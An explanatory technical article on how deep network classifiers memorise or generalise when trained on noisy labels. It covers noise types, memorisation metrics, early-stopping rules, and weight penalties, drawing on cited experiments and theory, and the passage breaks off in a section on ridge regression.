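# Label noise, weight penalties and the balance between memorising and generalising in deep networks

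## What do memorising and generalising mean when some labels are wrong?

A neural network classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9. Some of the labels are usually wrong, and researchers call these mistakes label noise. Checking labels by hand is slow and expensive, and Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that cheaper sources, such as online queries and crowdsourcing, inevitably introduce many mistakes.

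A network trained on noisy labels can learn the pattern in the correct ones and classify new inputs well, memorise the wrong ones example by example, or do both. Which of these happens depends on how many labels are wrong, any penalty on large weights, the number of layers and the length of training.

### A network and how it trains

A network passes its input through a series of layers. A dense layer, the simplest kind, computes each output by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, adding a constant and applying a simple non-linear function. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters. A layer's width is its number of outputs, and the network's depth is its number of layers.

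Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, used a small network of this kind on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network passes the 784 pixels of an image through two layers of width 512 and then a layer with ten outputs, one per digit. It has 669,706 parameters, or about eleven for each of the 60,000 training images.

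A final function, the softmax, turns the ten outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The training loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the labels. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy: for each example, take the probability p that the network gives to the label in the data, compute −log p, and average over the examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the slope of the loss L with respect to every weight w and moves the weight against it:

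w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256 images, so an epoch took 235 steps, and they trained for 200 epochs. Their optimiser was Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

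Training has no way to check whether a label is correct. If an image of a 3 is labelled 8, the loss falls when the network gives 8 a higher probability and 3 a lower one. Finding out whether the network has learned anything useful therefore requires a test set, a separate collection of examples not used in training. A network generalises if it does well on the test set, and it interpolates if it fits every label in the training set, including the wrong ones.

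### Four ways to make labels wrong

In most experiments, researchers corrupt a known share of the labels in a carefully labelled dataset, so they still have the true labels for comparison. The corruption rate, ρ, is the share of training examples they select for relabelling. Baygorrea and Gomes distinguish four rules for choosing the new label. The table shows each rule applied to ten equally common classes.

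| Noise type | New label of a selected example | Share of labels wrong | At ρ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over wrong classes | Any class except the true one, with equal chance | ρ | 20% |
| Uniform over all classes | Any class, with equal chance | ρ(N − 1)/N on average, for N classes | 18% |
| Permutation | The selected examples shuffle their labels among themselves | At most ρ | About 18% |
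| Pair-flip | The next class in a fixed order | ρ | 20% |

When an experimenter selects 20 of 100 examples and draws a new label for each at random from all ten classes, each draw has a one in ten chance of landing on the true class. On average, two of the 20 get their old label back and 18 end up wrong, which is 18% of the full set. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same fraction as p − p/K, where p is the corruption degree and K is the number of classes.

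Both conventions for uniform label noise are widely used. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, drew new labels from all classes, while Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, drew them only from the wrong classes. "20% noise" therefore means slightly different things in the two papers.

Whether noisy labels can include the correct digit matters little at low noise rates, but at 100% it changes the task. Labels drawn uniformly from all ten digits carry no information about the image, and Baygorrea and Gomes's network trained on such labels ended at 10.1% test accuracy, which is chance. When every label came from the wrong classes only, test accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network can be wrong that reliably only if it has learned something about the right answer. It can do so because each of those labels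 carries a little information, by identifying one digit that the image does not show.

Pair-flip noise simulates annotators who confuse only very similar classes, according to *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021). It makes the true label harder to identify than uniform noise does, because all the errors in a class carry the same wrong label. *SIGUA* (2018) illustrates this with five classes. With 45% pair-flip noise, 55% of a class keeps its true label and 45% gets the same wrong one, a lead of ten points. With 50% uniform noise, the true label keeps half of the class and each of the four other labels gets 12.5%, so the lead is 37.5 points even though more labels are wrong. *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (2021) requires the noise rate to stay below 50% for pair-flip noise and below (c − 1)/c for uniform noise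 over c classes, which is 90% for ten classes. Above these limits, the true label is no longer the most common one in its class.

Under all four rules, once the true class is known, the image has no bearing on whether its label is wrong or which wrong label it gets. A network that reproduces such errors on particular training images can only have memorised them, since there is no pattern to find. The rules are artificial in this respect, because human mistakes tend to fall on blurred or ambiguous images. Researchers call that kind of noise instance-dependent.

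### Errors that stay and errors that change

In the experiments so far, the errors are fixed before training begins. Nakkiran and colleagues state that they sampled the noise "only once and not per epoch". Zhang and colleagues explain that keeping random labels the same from epoch to epoch gives the network something to fit over repeated passes.

An experimenter can instead draw new errors at every training step, so that no single error lasts long enough for the network to memorise it. *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023) defines this kind of label noise as drawing a fresh noisy label each time training uses an example. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) uses a similar setup for numerical targets, with new mean-zero noise at each step.

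Fixed label errors can do far more harm than errors redrawn during training. *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) redrew labels in every batch, uniformly over all classes. At a noise rate of 90% on MNIST, 81% of the labels in a batch are wrong on average, but LeNet, a small convolutional network, still reached over 98% test accuracy. Over many passes, each image has its true label 19% of the time and any given wrong label only 9% of the time, so the true label is the most frequent. With 80% of the labels wrong and fixed, Baygorrea and Gomes's network finished at 20% test accuracy. The two networks and their training differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 80 percentage points. From here on, label noise means fixed errors unless otherwise stated.

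### Measuring what a network has memorised

Liu and colleagues sort the wrongly labelled training examples by what the network predicts for them, and Baygorrea and Gomes use this sorting to define two fractions. The memorised fraction is the share of these examples for which the network predicts the wrong label it was given. The retained fraction is the share for which it predicts the true class. The two need not add up to one, because the network can also predict some other class. When 80% of the labels were wrong, the share predicted as some other class reached 36% partway through Baygorrea and Gomes's training runs.

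A network can match some wrong labels by luck, so the memorised fraction has a chance level, which is the value it would take if predictions did not depend on which examples had wrong labels. Under uniform noise up to 80%, the chance level is about 2% or less and hardly matters. Under 40% pair-flip noise, it was 19% after one epoch, because the network was already confusing each digit with the next one, whether or not the image had a wrong label. Baygorrea and Gomes correct for this by computing (M − C)/(1 − C), where M is the memorised fraction and C is the chance level.

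Generalisation needs its own measure, and here it is clean test accuracy, the share of unseen examples for which the network predicts the true class. Some papers score the network on test labels with the same noise as the training labels, which gives much lower numbers. With 40% uniform noise over wrong classes, a perfect classifier agrees with only 60% of noisy test labels. In general, a network with clean accuracy a scores

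a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ/(N − 1)

on the noisy test set, if its mistakes have nothing to do with the test noise. This is a straight-line function of a, so the ranking of two networks stays the same (as long as the true label remains the most common in its class), but the figures themselves are not comparable.

### An example with nearest neighbours

The memorised fraction is measured on training examples and clean test accuracy on new ones, so neither determines the other. Their relationship can be seen in a much simpler method than a neural network. Suppose two classes lie in well-separated regions, training examples densely cover both regions, and 40% of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong.

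A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training example. That example almost certainly belongs to the right class, but its label is correct only 60% of the time, so clean test accuracy is about 60%. On the training set, the closest example to any point is the point itself, so the classifier reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, and its memorised fraction is 100%.

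When the k nearest examples vote, each has a 60% chance of carrying the right label, and the majority is right more often than any single example. Clean accuracy rises to 65% with three neighbours, 75% with eleven and about 98% with 101. The memorised fraction also falls sharply. With 101 neighbours, a wrongly labelled training point has only one vote, and the classifier returns its wrong label only about 3% of the time. The vote is more accurate still with ten classes and uniform noise, because the wrong labels are split among nine other classes.

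Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, proved two limits for two classes with equal noise rates. As the training set grows, the error of the single nearest neighbour tends to the noise rate if the classes are separable. The error of the vote among the k nearest neighbours tends to the best possible error if k grows without limit but shrinks towards zero as a share of the data. Their error bound for finite samples is loose, since for 101 neighbours and 40% noise it is about 40%, while a direct count gives an error of 2%.

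Both classifiers use the same labels. One relies on each label separately while the other averages labels over a neighbourhood, and this difference alone raises clean accuracy from 60% to nearly 100%.

Neural networks that fit all their training labels often behave more like the copier. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) took CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reduced the labels to "animal" and "object", and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. They then trained a network to zero training error. Although it had never had a label for "cat", it classified roughly 30% of the *test* cats as objects, and its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. Baygorrea and Gomes's network, trained with 40% wrong labels, had a memorised fraction of 98% at the end of training and reached 66% clean test accuracy, a little above what copying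 would give and far below what the vote would give.

### Penalties on the weights

A penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows with the size of the weights. The L2 penalty adds (λ/2)Σw², the sum of the squared weights times a constant, and the L1 penalty adds λΣ|w|, the sum of their absolute values. The strength λ is the experimenter's choice. The slope of the L2 term is λw, so the gradient step becomes

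w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

The slope of the L1 term is λ times the sign of w, which gives

w ← w − ηλ sign(w) − η ∂L/∂w

L2 therefore shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, while L1 moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. If ηλ = 0.001 and we ignore the data, ten steps of either penalty reduce a weight of 1 to 0.99. A weight of 0.01 falls only to 0.0099 under L2 but reaches zero under L1, where it stays unless the gradient of the data loss with respect to that weight exceeds λ in magnitude. This is how L1 produces sparse networks, in which many weights are exactly zero.

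Practitioners also call the L2 penalty weight decay because of the factor (1 − ηλ). Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* notes that the L2 penalty and weight decay are algebraically identical under plain SGD but differ under Adam. Adam rescales the slope of the loss separately for each weight, including the part that comes from an L2 term in the loss. True weight decay, as in the variant AdamW, multiplies the weights directly, so it is not rescaled. The effect of a given λ also depends on whether the L2 penalty includes a factor of one half. Lecture slides from RPI leave it out, so the same λ shrinks the weights twice as fast.

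The term "kernel" penalty often appears in software documentation. In Keras, a widely used library for building networks, the kernel of a dense layer "is a weights matrix created by the layer", according to Keras' *Dense layer*, and the kernel of a convolutional layer is the set of filters that slide across the image. The option kernel_regularizer, described in Keras' *Layer weight regularizers*, penalises these weights one layer at a time and adds the result to the loss. A separate option penalises the additive constants, which SDSU's lecture slides advise against because it frequently causes underfitting. This use of "kernel" is unrelated to kernel methods, a family of algorithms that compare examples using a similarity function.

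Weight penalties may work against memorising. Fleuret, in *L2 and L1 penalties*, describes the main effect of L2 as keeping the parameters near zero and less dependent on the data, which raises training error but narrows the gap between training and test error. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* cites a 2020 result by Li and colleagues that large networks have to move their weights far from their starting values to fit noisy labels. A penalty on large weights would seem to make this harder, although it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values.

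### What classical statistics predicts

The traditional account of memorising and generalising rests on bias and variance. If we train the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much the predictions scatter from one sample to the next. (The additive constants in a layer are also called biases, but they are unrelated.) For squared error, the expected error on new data is the squared bias plus the variance plus a remainder that no model can remove.

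The number of neighbours in the example, k, trades bias against variance. With k = 1 the bias is small but the variance is large, since a fresh draw of the label errors changes many of the predictions. This classifier overfits, meaning that it fits the chance features of its own sample. A larger k averages out the errors, but if k grows to the size of the whole training set, every point gets the same answer and the classifier is right about half the time. It then underfits, meaning that it is too rigid to capture the real pattern.

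*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the corresponding view in statistical learning theory. The goal is a low true risk, the probability of misclassifying a new example, but a learner can observe only its error on the training sample. The theory guarantees that the two are close when the class of available models is simple relative to the amount of data. As the class becomes richer, training error falls while true risk first falls and then rises, so a perfect fit to the training data is a warning sign of overfitting. Nakkiran and colleagues sum up the conventional wisdom as "larger models are worse" once complexity passes a threshold.

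This account makes predictions about networks trained with some wrong labels. Extra layers and epochs add flexibility, so past some point they should raise the memorised fraction and lower clean test accuracy. L1 and L2 penalties remove flexibility and should do the reverse, until they become so strong that the network underfits. The more labels are wrong, the more a close fit should lower clean test accuracy, and a network that fits every wrong label should generalise badly. By the end of the 2010s, results on large networks were hard to reconcile with this account. Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can fit even completely random labels. In 2018 Belkin and colleagues described and named double descent, in which test error rises as the theory predicts and then falls again as the model keeps growing. Nakkiran and colleagues then demonstrated it across a range of modern networks.

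## How does a network come to fit wrong labels as training proceeds?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a network can fit labels with no pattern by replacing the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random classes. They trained several standard networks on these labels, using the same settings as for the true labels. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels and 9.8% test accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. A dense network with three hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) also fitted every random label, and one with a single hidden layer fitted 99.3%.

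Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. The loss was slow to start falling, but the networks then converged quickly. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without retuning. Several networks still fitted random labels almost perfectly with weight decay switched on. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted all the labels at every corruption rate, while test error rose steadily towards 90%.

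These results undercut the classical guarantees, which require a class of models too simple to fit every labelling. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of a class's capacity, measures how closely the best model in the class can match random ±1 labels, averaged over many draws. If the class contains a perfect match for each draw, the measure takes its maximum value of 1 and the bound on test error rules nothing out. Yet the same networks generalised well when the labels were correct, so their capacity alone cannot determine how well they generalise.

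### Why so few weights are enough

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with two layers and 2n + d weights can match any n target values on any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose d weights a that turn each input z into a single number x = a·z, with no two inputs getting the same number. Sort the examples so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. Choose n thresholds that alternate with these numbers: b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Hidden unit j computes max(x − bⱼ, 0), which is zero for every example before the j-th.
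3. Choose the n output weights in order. Only the first unit responds to the first example, so w₁ can set that output to its target. The second example also activates the second unit, so w₂ can correct the second output without disturbing the first, and so on.

Suppose three examples at x = 1, 2 and 3 have targets 1, 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first output is 0.5w₁, which must equal 1, so w₁ = 2. The second is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂, which must equal 0, so w₂ = −6. The third gives w₃ = 10. The weights grow in magnitude because each one must cancel the effect of those before it.

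For MNIST the formula gives 120,784 weights, less than a fifth of the number in Baygorrea and Gomes's network. However, the two-layer construction needs a hidden layer with 60,000 units, and the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. It does not show whether gradient descent will find a fit, or what the network will learn on the way.

### Patterns first, wrong labels later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with random pixels, the error rates of the examples differed no more than chance would produce. Real data therefore contain easy examples, which the network can classify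 after one epoch because they fit patterns shared by many images.

Arpit and colleagues then randomised the labels of 20% to 80% of the training examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, and fell as it fitted the rest. To measure how intricate the network's decision boundaries were, the researchers calculated the share of images for which a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice could change the predicted class. This share rose sharply as the network moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise.

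Baygorrea and Gomes tracked the same process epoch by epoch. They trained their MNIST network with no weight decay and a constant learning rate of 0.001, and drew each wrong label uniformly from the incorrect classes. The table gives averages over ten runs at each noise rate. Each run used a different seed, which set the initial weights, the order of the batches and the label errors.

| Labels wrong | Best clean test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when 10% / 50% / 90% of wrong labels are memorised | Final clean test accuracy | Final memorised fraction |
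|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109.1 | – | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 / 18.2 / 44.2 | 85.5% | 98% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 / 20.1 / 44.5 | 65.9% | 98% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 / 20.9 / 49.8 | 43.0% | 97% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 / 23.2 / 71.8 | 20.0% | 96% |

At 40% noise, clean test accuracy peaked at 96.5% near epoch 5. At that point the network predicted the true class for 95.7% of the wrongly labelled training images and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels, so its predictions on the training images were far more accurate than the labels. By the time it had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels, test accuracy had fallen to 65.9%. At every noise rate, final test accuracy equalled the share of correct labels or was a few points above it.

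The noise rate had surprisingly little effect on how soon the network memorised half of the wrong labels. With 80% noise there were 48,000 wrong labels, compared with 12,000 at 20%, but the network reached the halfway point only five epochs later. The last wrong labels took much longer to memorise at 80% noise.

The delay before memorisation makes wrong labels easy to detect early in training. Baygorrea and Gomes averaged each image's loss over the first ten epochs and compared random pairs, each containing one wrongly labelled and one correctly labelled image. The wrongly labelled image had the higher loss in 97.7% to 99.9% of pairs, depending on the noise rate. When they averaged over the first 50 epochs instead, the figure at 80% noise fell to 72%, because by then the network had fitted many of the wrong labels.

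### Does the optimiser matter?

Baygorrea and Gomes count a run as interpolating when it reaches 99.9% accuracy on the training labels. None of the noisy runs in the table did, so they repeated the experiment with other training procedures, again with ten seeds per noise rate. SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past steps to each new one, interpolated in every run, typically between epochs 113 and 122. With Adam and a learning rate that shrinks along a cosine curve, three quarters of the runs interpolated. With Adam and weight decay of 0.0001, only 3% did.

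Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in all four settings. Averaged over noise rates from 20% to 80%, accuracy at the final epoch was 40.3 percentage points below the best epoch in the original runs, 39.8 with SGD, 38.3 with the cosine schedule and 39.5 with weight decay. Fitting the last few wrong labels therefore did little further harm, and weight decay at this strength gave almost no protection.

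When Baygorrea and Gomes extended the Adam runs to 400 epochs at 80% and 100% noise, the memorised fraction rose from 96% to about 98%, but still no run interpolated. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the average drop was 35.7 points. All of these runs used the same dense network and synthetic noise, so they show that the pattern holds across the optimisers tested but not that it holds for other architectures.

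### Why the pattern comes first

A linear model explains the order of learning. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs and let y be the list of labels, written as numbers. The model predicts Xw, and we train it on the squared loss ½‖y − Xw‖², starting from w = 0. If the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, a limit called gradient flow, the weights follow

dw/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xw)

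The singular value decomposition splits X into separate directions. Each has a strength s, its singular value, and a pattern u, a list with one entry per training example. Let c be the component of the model's predictions along u. Multiplying the equation above by X and projecting onto u gives

dc/dt = s²(u·y − c), and therefore c(t) = (1 − e^(−ts²)) u·y

The model thus fits each direction independently, and the factor 1 − e^(−ts²) is the share it has fitted by time t. At t = 0.05, the model has fitted 99.3% of a direction with s² = 100 (1 − e⁻⁵) but only 4.9% of one with s² = 1 (1 − e^(−0.05)).

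Directions are strong when many examples share them. Suppose that 1,000 training examples form ten tight clusters of 100, and that all examples in a cluster have the same true label, +1 or −1. Suppose the clusters give ten strong directions with s² = 100, and the small differences between individual examples give 990 weak ones with s² = 1. The true labels lie entirely in the strong directions because they are constant within each cluster. Random label errors shift each cluster's average label, but the differences they create within a cluster lie entirely in the weak directions.

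If 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the average label in a cluster with true label +1 is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and each wrong label lies 1.2 below this average. At t = 0.05 the model has fitted nearly all of the cluster average but only about 5% of each example's own deviation from it. Its prediction for a wrongly labelled example is on average 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14, which still has the correct sign. The prediction changes sign at about t = 0.18. By t = 3 the model has fitted 95% of the deviation and predicts −0.94, close to the wrong label of −1. Like the MNIST network, the model first predicts the true label and later memorises the wrong one.

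### A theorem for networks

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that a neural network can behave in the same way. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The inputs have length 1 and form K clusters of similar size, each within a small radius ε₀ of its centre. All inputs in a cluster share one true label.
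- Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes are at least δ apart. In each cluster, at most a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, with ρ ≤ δ/8.
- The network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. Gradient descent on the squared loss trains the first-layer weights from a random start, while the output weights stay fixed.
- The hidden layer has at least a constant times K²‖C‖⁴/λ⁴ units, and ε₀ is at most a constant times δλ²/K². Here C is the matrix of cluster centres, ‖C‖ is its largest singular value, and λ measures how well the network can tell the centres apart.

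Under these conditions, after a number of steps proportional to ‖C‖²/λ, the network's output is with high probability closest to the *true* label for every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre, including the training examples whose labels are wrong. The required width depends on the number of clusters and their geometry but not on the number of training examples. Li and colleagues also proved that overfitting the wrong labels takes many more steps and moves the weights far from their starting values.

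The theorem allows much less noise than networks tolerate in practice. With two classes labelled −1 and +1, δ is 2 and up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. With ten evenly spaced labels, δ is 2/9 and the limit falls to 2.8%. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with half of the labels corrupted. They stopped training early, and the network still predicted the true labels of almost all its training images.

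### How the gradient changes sides

Liu and colleagues derived how wrong labels affect the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For each image and class, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output for that class, before the softmax, is p − y, where p is the probability the network gives the class and y is 1 if the label names that class and 0 otherwise. A wrong label sets y to 0 for the true class, so the image pushes the output for that class down instead of up.

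Early in training, wrong labels push down an image's true class only weakly. An untrained network with ten classes gives the true class a probability p of about 0.1, so a correct label pushes that class up with strength 0.9 and a wrong label pushes it down with strength 0.1. At 40% noise, the average push per image is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 upwards and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 downwards. The network therefore learns the true classes almost as if the wrong labels were absent.

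As the network improves, the upward push shrinks and the downward push grows. Once the network gives the true class a probability of 0.6, the upward push is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the downward push is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so they cancel. The network can then lower the loss further only by treating images of the same class differently, and the simplest way to do that is to fit each image's own label. This calculation is consistent with Baygorrea and Gomes's results at 40% noise, where the average probability of the predicted class was 0.61 around epoch 6, just after test accuracy peaked.

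Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularisation prevents this shift instead of stopping training before it happens. It adds a term to the loss that pulls each prediction towards a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. The early predictions are mostly correct even where the labels are wrong, so the term offsets the effect of the wrong labels, and the correctly labelled examples continue to dominate the gradient.

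### Choosing when to stop

To stop at the right epoch, a practitioner needs a rule that works without the true labels. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several such rules. The table shows how many percentage points of clean test accuracy each rule lost relative to the best epoch, averaged over ten runs.

| Stopping rule | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final epoch | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
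| Training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of mean complexity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 images | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Label Wave | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Waiting for the training loss to level off is almost as bad as never stopping, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorises.

Baygorrea and Gomes proposed the complexity rule themselves. Their complexity score is zero both for an even guess over all classes and for complete certainty, so its average peaks when predictions are moderately confident. At 20% and 40% noise, the peak came around epochs 4 to 6, close to the best epoch. At 60% and 80% noise, confidence rose so slowly that the peak came around epochs 20 and 32, when memorisation was well under way.

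Noisy validation means setting aside some images with their noisy labels and stopping training when accuracy on them peaks. It works because accuracy on noisy labels is a linear function of clean accuracy, as the formula in the previous section shows, so both peak at the same epoch. The slope of that line is 1 − ρ − ρ/(N − 1), which is 0.56 at 40% noise and ten classes but only 0.11 at 80%. At 80% noise, a nine-point fall in clean accuracy therefore lowers accuracy on the noisy labels by only one point, so the rule needs more images to detect it. At that noise level, the rule lost 3.8 points with 500 images, 2.0 with 1,000 and 0.8 with 5,000.

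Label Wave, a rule that Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, needs no held-out images. It counts how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training at the first minimum in that count. Predictions settle as the network learns the shared pattern, then start changing again as it memorises. Baygorrea and Gomes selected the version in the table using clean labels, which a practitioner would not have. Smoothing the count over five epochs raised the loss in test accuracy at 80% noise to 5.6 points, because accuracy fell quickly after its peak. In their tests with other optimisers, with Fashion-MNIST and with pair-flip noise, noisy validation and Label Wave each lost no more than two points on average.

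### When early stopping does not help

Stopping early does not always help, because in some networks test error falls a second time as training continues, and in others it hardly rises at all. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and 1,400 images of automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". In a two-layer convolutional network, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually declined as the network memorised the automobiles. Large convolutional networks with more layers reached their best accuracy only after they had fitted every automobile, and their accuracy stayed close to that level afterwards.

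This is very different from the 31-point drop in the MNIST network at 40% noise. One possible reason is the architecture, since Baygorrea and Gomes used a dense network. Another is that the automobiles look unlike the test images, so memorising them may interfere less. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová checked the second possibility by putting the random labels on cats and dogs instead. The deeper networks still did best after memorising them, though some of those trained with the squared loss got visibly worse later. However, only 20% of the labels in that test were random, and about half of those were correct by luck, so the noise was much milder than in the MNIST runs. The best accuracy also varied with the share of random labels, so a flat curve does not mean that the wrong labels did no harm.

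To find out when early stopping helps in general, they analysed a model they could solve exactly. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels follows a linear rule, and the rest are coin flips. The learner is a kernel method trained by gradient flow, which also describes very wide networks whose weights barely move. When the inputs have many dimensions, the learner's similarity function reduces to two parts. A linear part of strength μ₁² fits the rule and generalises to new inputs. A second part of strength μ⋆² connects each training example only to itself, so it can fit a single label without changing predictions elsewhere.

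In this model, early stopping improves test accuracy exactly when

μ₁/μ⋆ > [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

The threshold is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.55 at 40%, so more noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. The amount of training data does not affect the threshold. For kernels below it, test error keeps falling until the learner has fitted every label. The kernel at the threshold, when fully trained, has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

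The time filter shows why. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's model, a direction with squared singular value s² contributes to predictions on new inputs in proportion to

s²/(s² + b) × (1 − e^(−τ(s² + b))), where b = (μ⋆/μ₁)² and τ is rescaled time

The second factor is the same kind of filter as before and tends to one as training proceeds. The first stays fixed, so it suppresses weak directions permanently. At the threshold for 20% random labels, b is 1.45, so a direction with s² = 3 keeps 67% of its effect on new inputs and one with s² = 0.1 keeps only 6%. Early stopping suppresses weak directions by leaving them partly fitted, but here the learner can finish fitting the training labels because most of what it fits in those directions doesn't affect its predictions on new inputs.

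For the one kernel whose penalty Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped in detail, training too long worsened performance by only a few tenths of a percentage point over most of the range. The model therefore explains the flat curves of the deep networks better than the collapse on MNIST. It does not explain how a deep network could reach a favourable balance between the two parts during training.

### Where the linear account fails

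In a linear model or a fixed kernel, the directions and their strengths stay the same throughout training. In a neural network, the first layers also change, so the network can create new directions or strengthen old ones. Theories that include this have reached less favourable conclusions about long training. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a shallow network. In the first stage of training, the slope of the loss is almost equal in size for all examples, between 0.49 and 0.51, so correctly and wrongly labelled examples have about equal influence, and the majority determines what the network learns. According to Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, this paper and a second 2025 analysis of shallow networks found that fitting the noisy labels eventually harms generalisation, the opposite of what they saw in deep networks.

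Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs*, tracked the first-layer weights of two-layer ReLU networks. At first, label noise mainly slowed the weights' growth and left their directions largely unchanged. This matches the linear example, in which flipping 40% of the labels shrank a cluster's average label from 1 to 0.2 without changing its sign. Later, correctly and wrongly labelled examples began to have competing effects on both the size and the direction of the weights, which cannot happen when the directions are fixed.

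In their MNIST experiments, this competition could reach a balance before the network memorised the wrong labels, so memorisation did not require much distortion of the first layer. That seems to conflict with the proof by Li and colleagues that overfitting moves the weights far from their starting point. The two results may be compatible, because Li and colleagues froze the output weights, so only the first layer could memorise. In a network that trains both layers, the output layer could do much of the memorising.

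In deeper networks, memorisation shows clearly in the last layer. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, computed the last layer's gradient for each training example and measured how many directions these gradients effectively occupy. This effective rank is four if the gradients spread evenly over four directions and close to one if a single direction dominates. The effective rank rose while networks memorised wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. In one set of runs, it peaked at 29 with clean labels and at 97 with 60% of the labels corrupted.

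Bathula and Joshi proved that extra gradient in a direction raises the effective rank if that direction was weak or unused. Wrong labels tend to add gradient in such directions. At the peak, between 69% and 96% of the 100 examples that raised the rank most had wrong labels, in convolutional networks and in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The figure was 94% when the wrong labels were mistakes by human annotators. As in the linear model, wrong labels mostly occupy weak directions, but in these networks the strengths of the directions change during training, so a filter computed at the start cannot predict when each label will be memorised.

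## Does an L2 penalty stop a network from fitting wrong labels?

At the strengths practitioners usually choose, an L2 penalty does little to stop a network from memorising wrong labels. In a linear model, however, an L2 penalty can suppress the effect of label errors much as early stopping does, even when training runs to the end.

### The ridge filter

Ridge regression is a linear model trained with the squared loss and an L2 penalty. It minimises

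½‖y − Xw‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The singular value decomposition of X again splits the problem into separate directions. For a direction with singular value s, let a be the model's weight and b = u·y the component of the labels. The model predicts sa, and a minimises

½(b − sa)² + (λ/2)a²

Setting the slope −s(b − sa) + λa to zero gives a = sb/(s² + λ). The prediction is therefore

sa = s²/(s² + λ) × b

The fully trained model fits a share s²/(s² + λ) of the labels in that direction. With λ = 10, this share is 0.91 for a strong direction (s² = 100) and 0.09 for a weak one (s² = 1).

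Under gradient flow, the L2 penalty shrinks the weight in every direction at the same rate λ, while the data loss pulls the weight back towards the value that fits the data at rate s². With λ = 10, the data loss's rate is ten times the penalty's in the strong direction and a tenth of it in the weak one.

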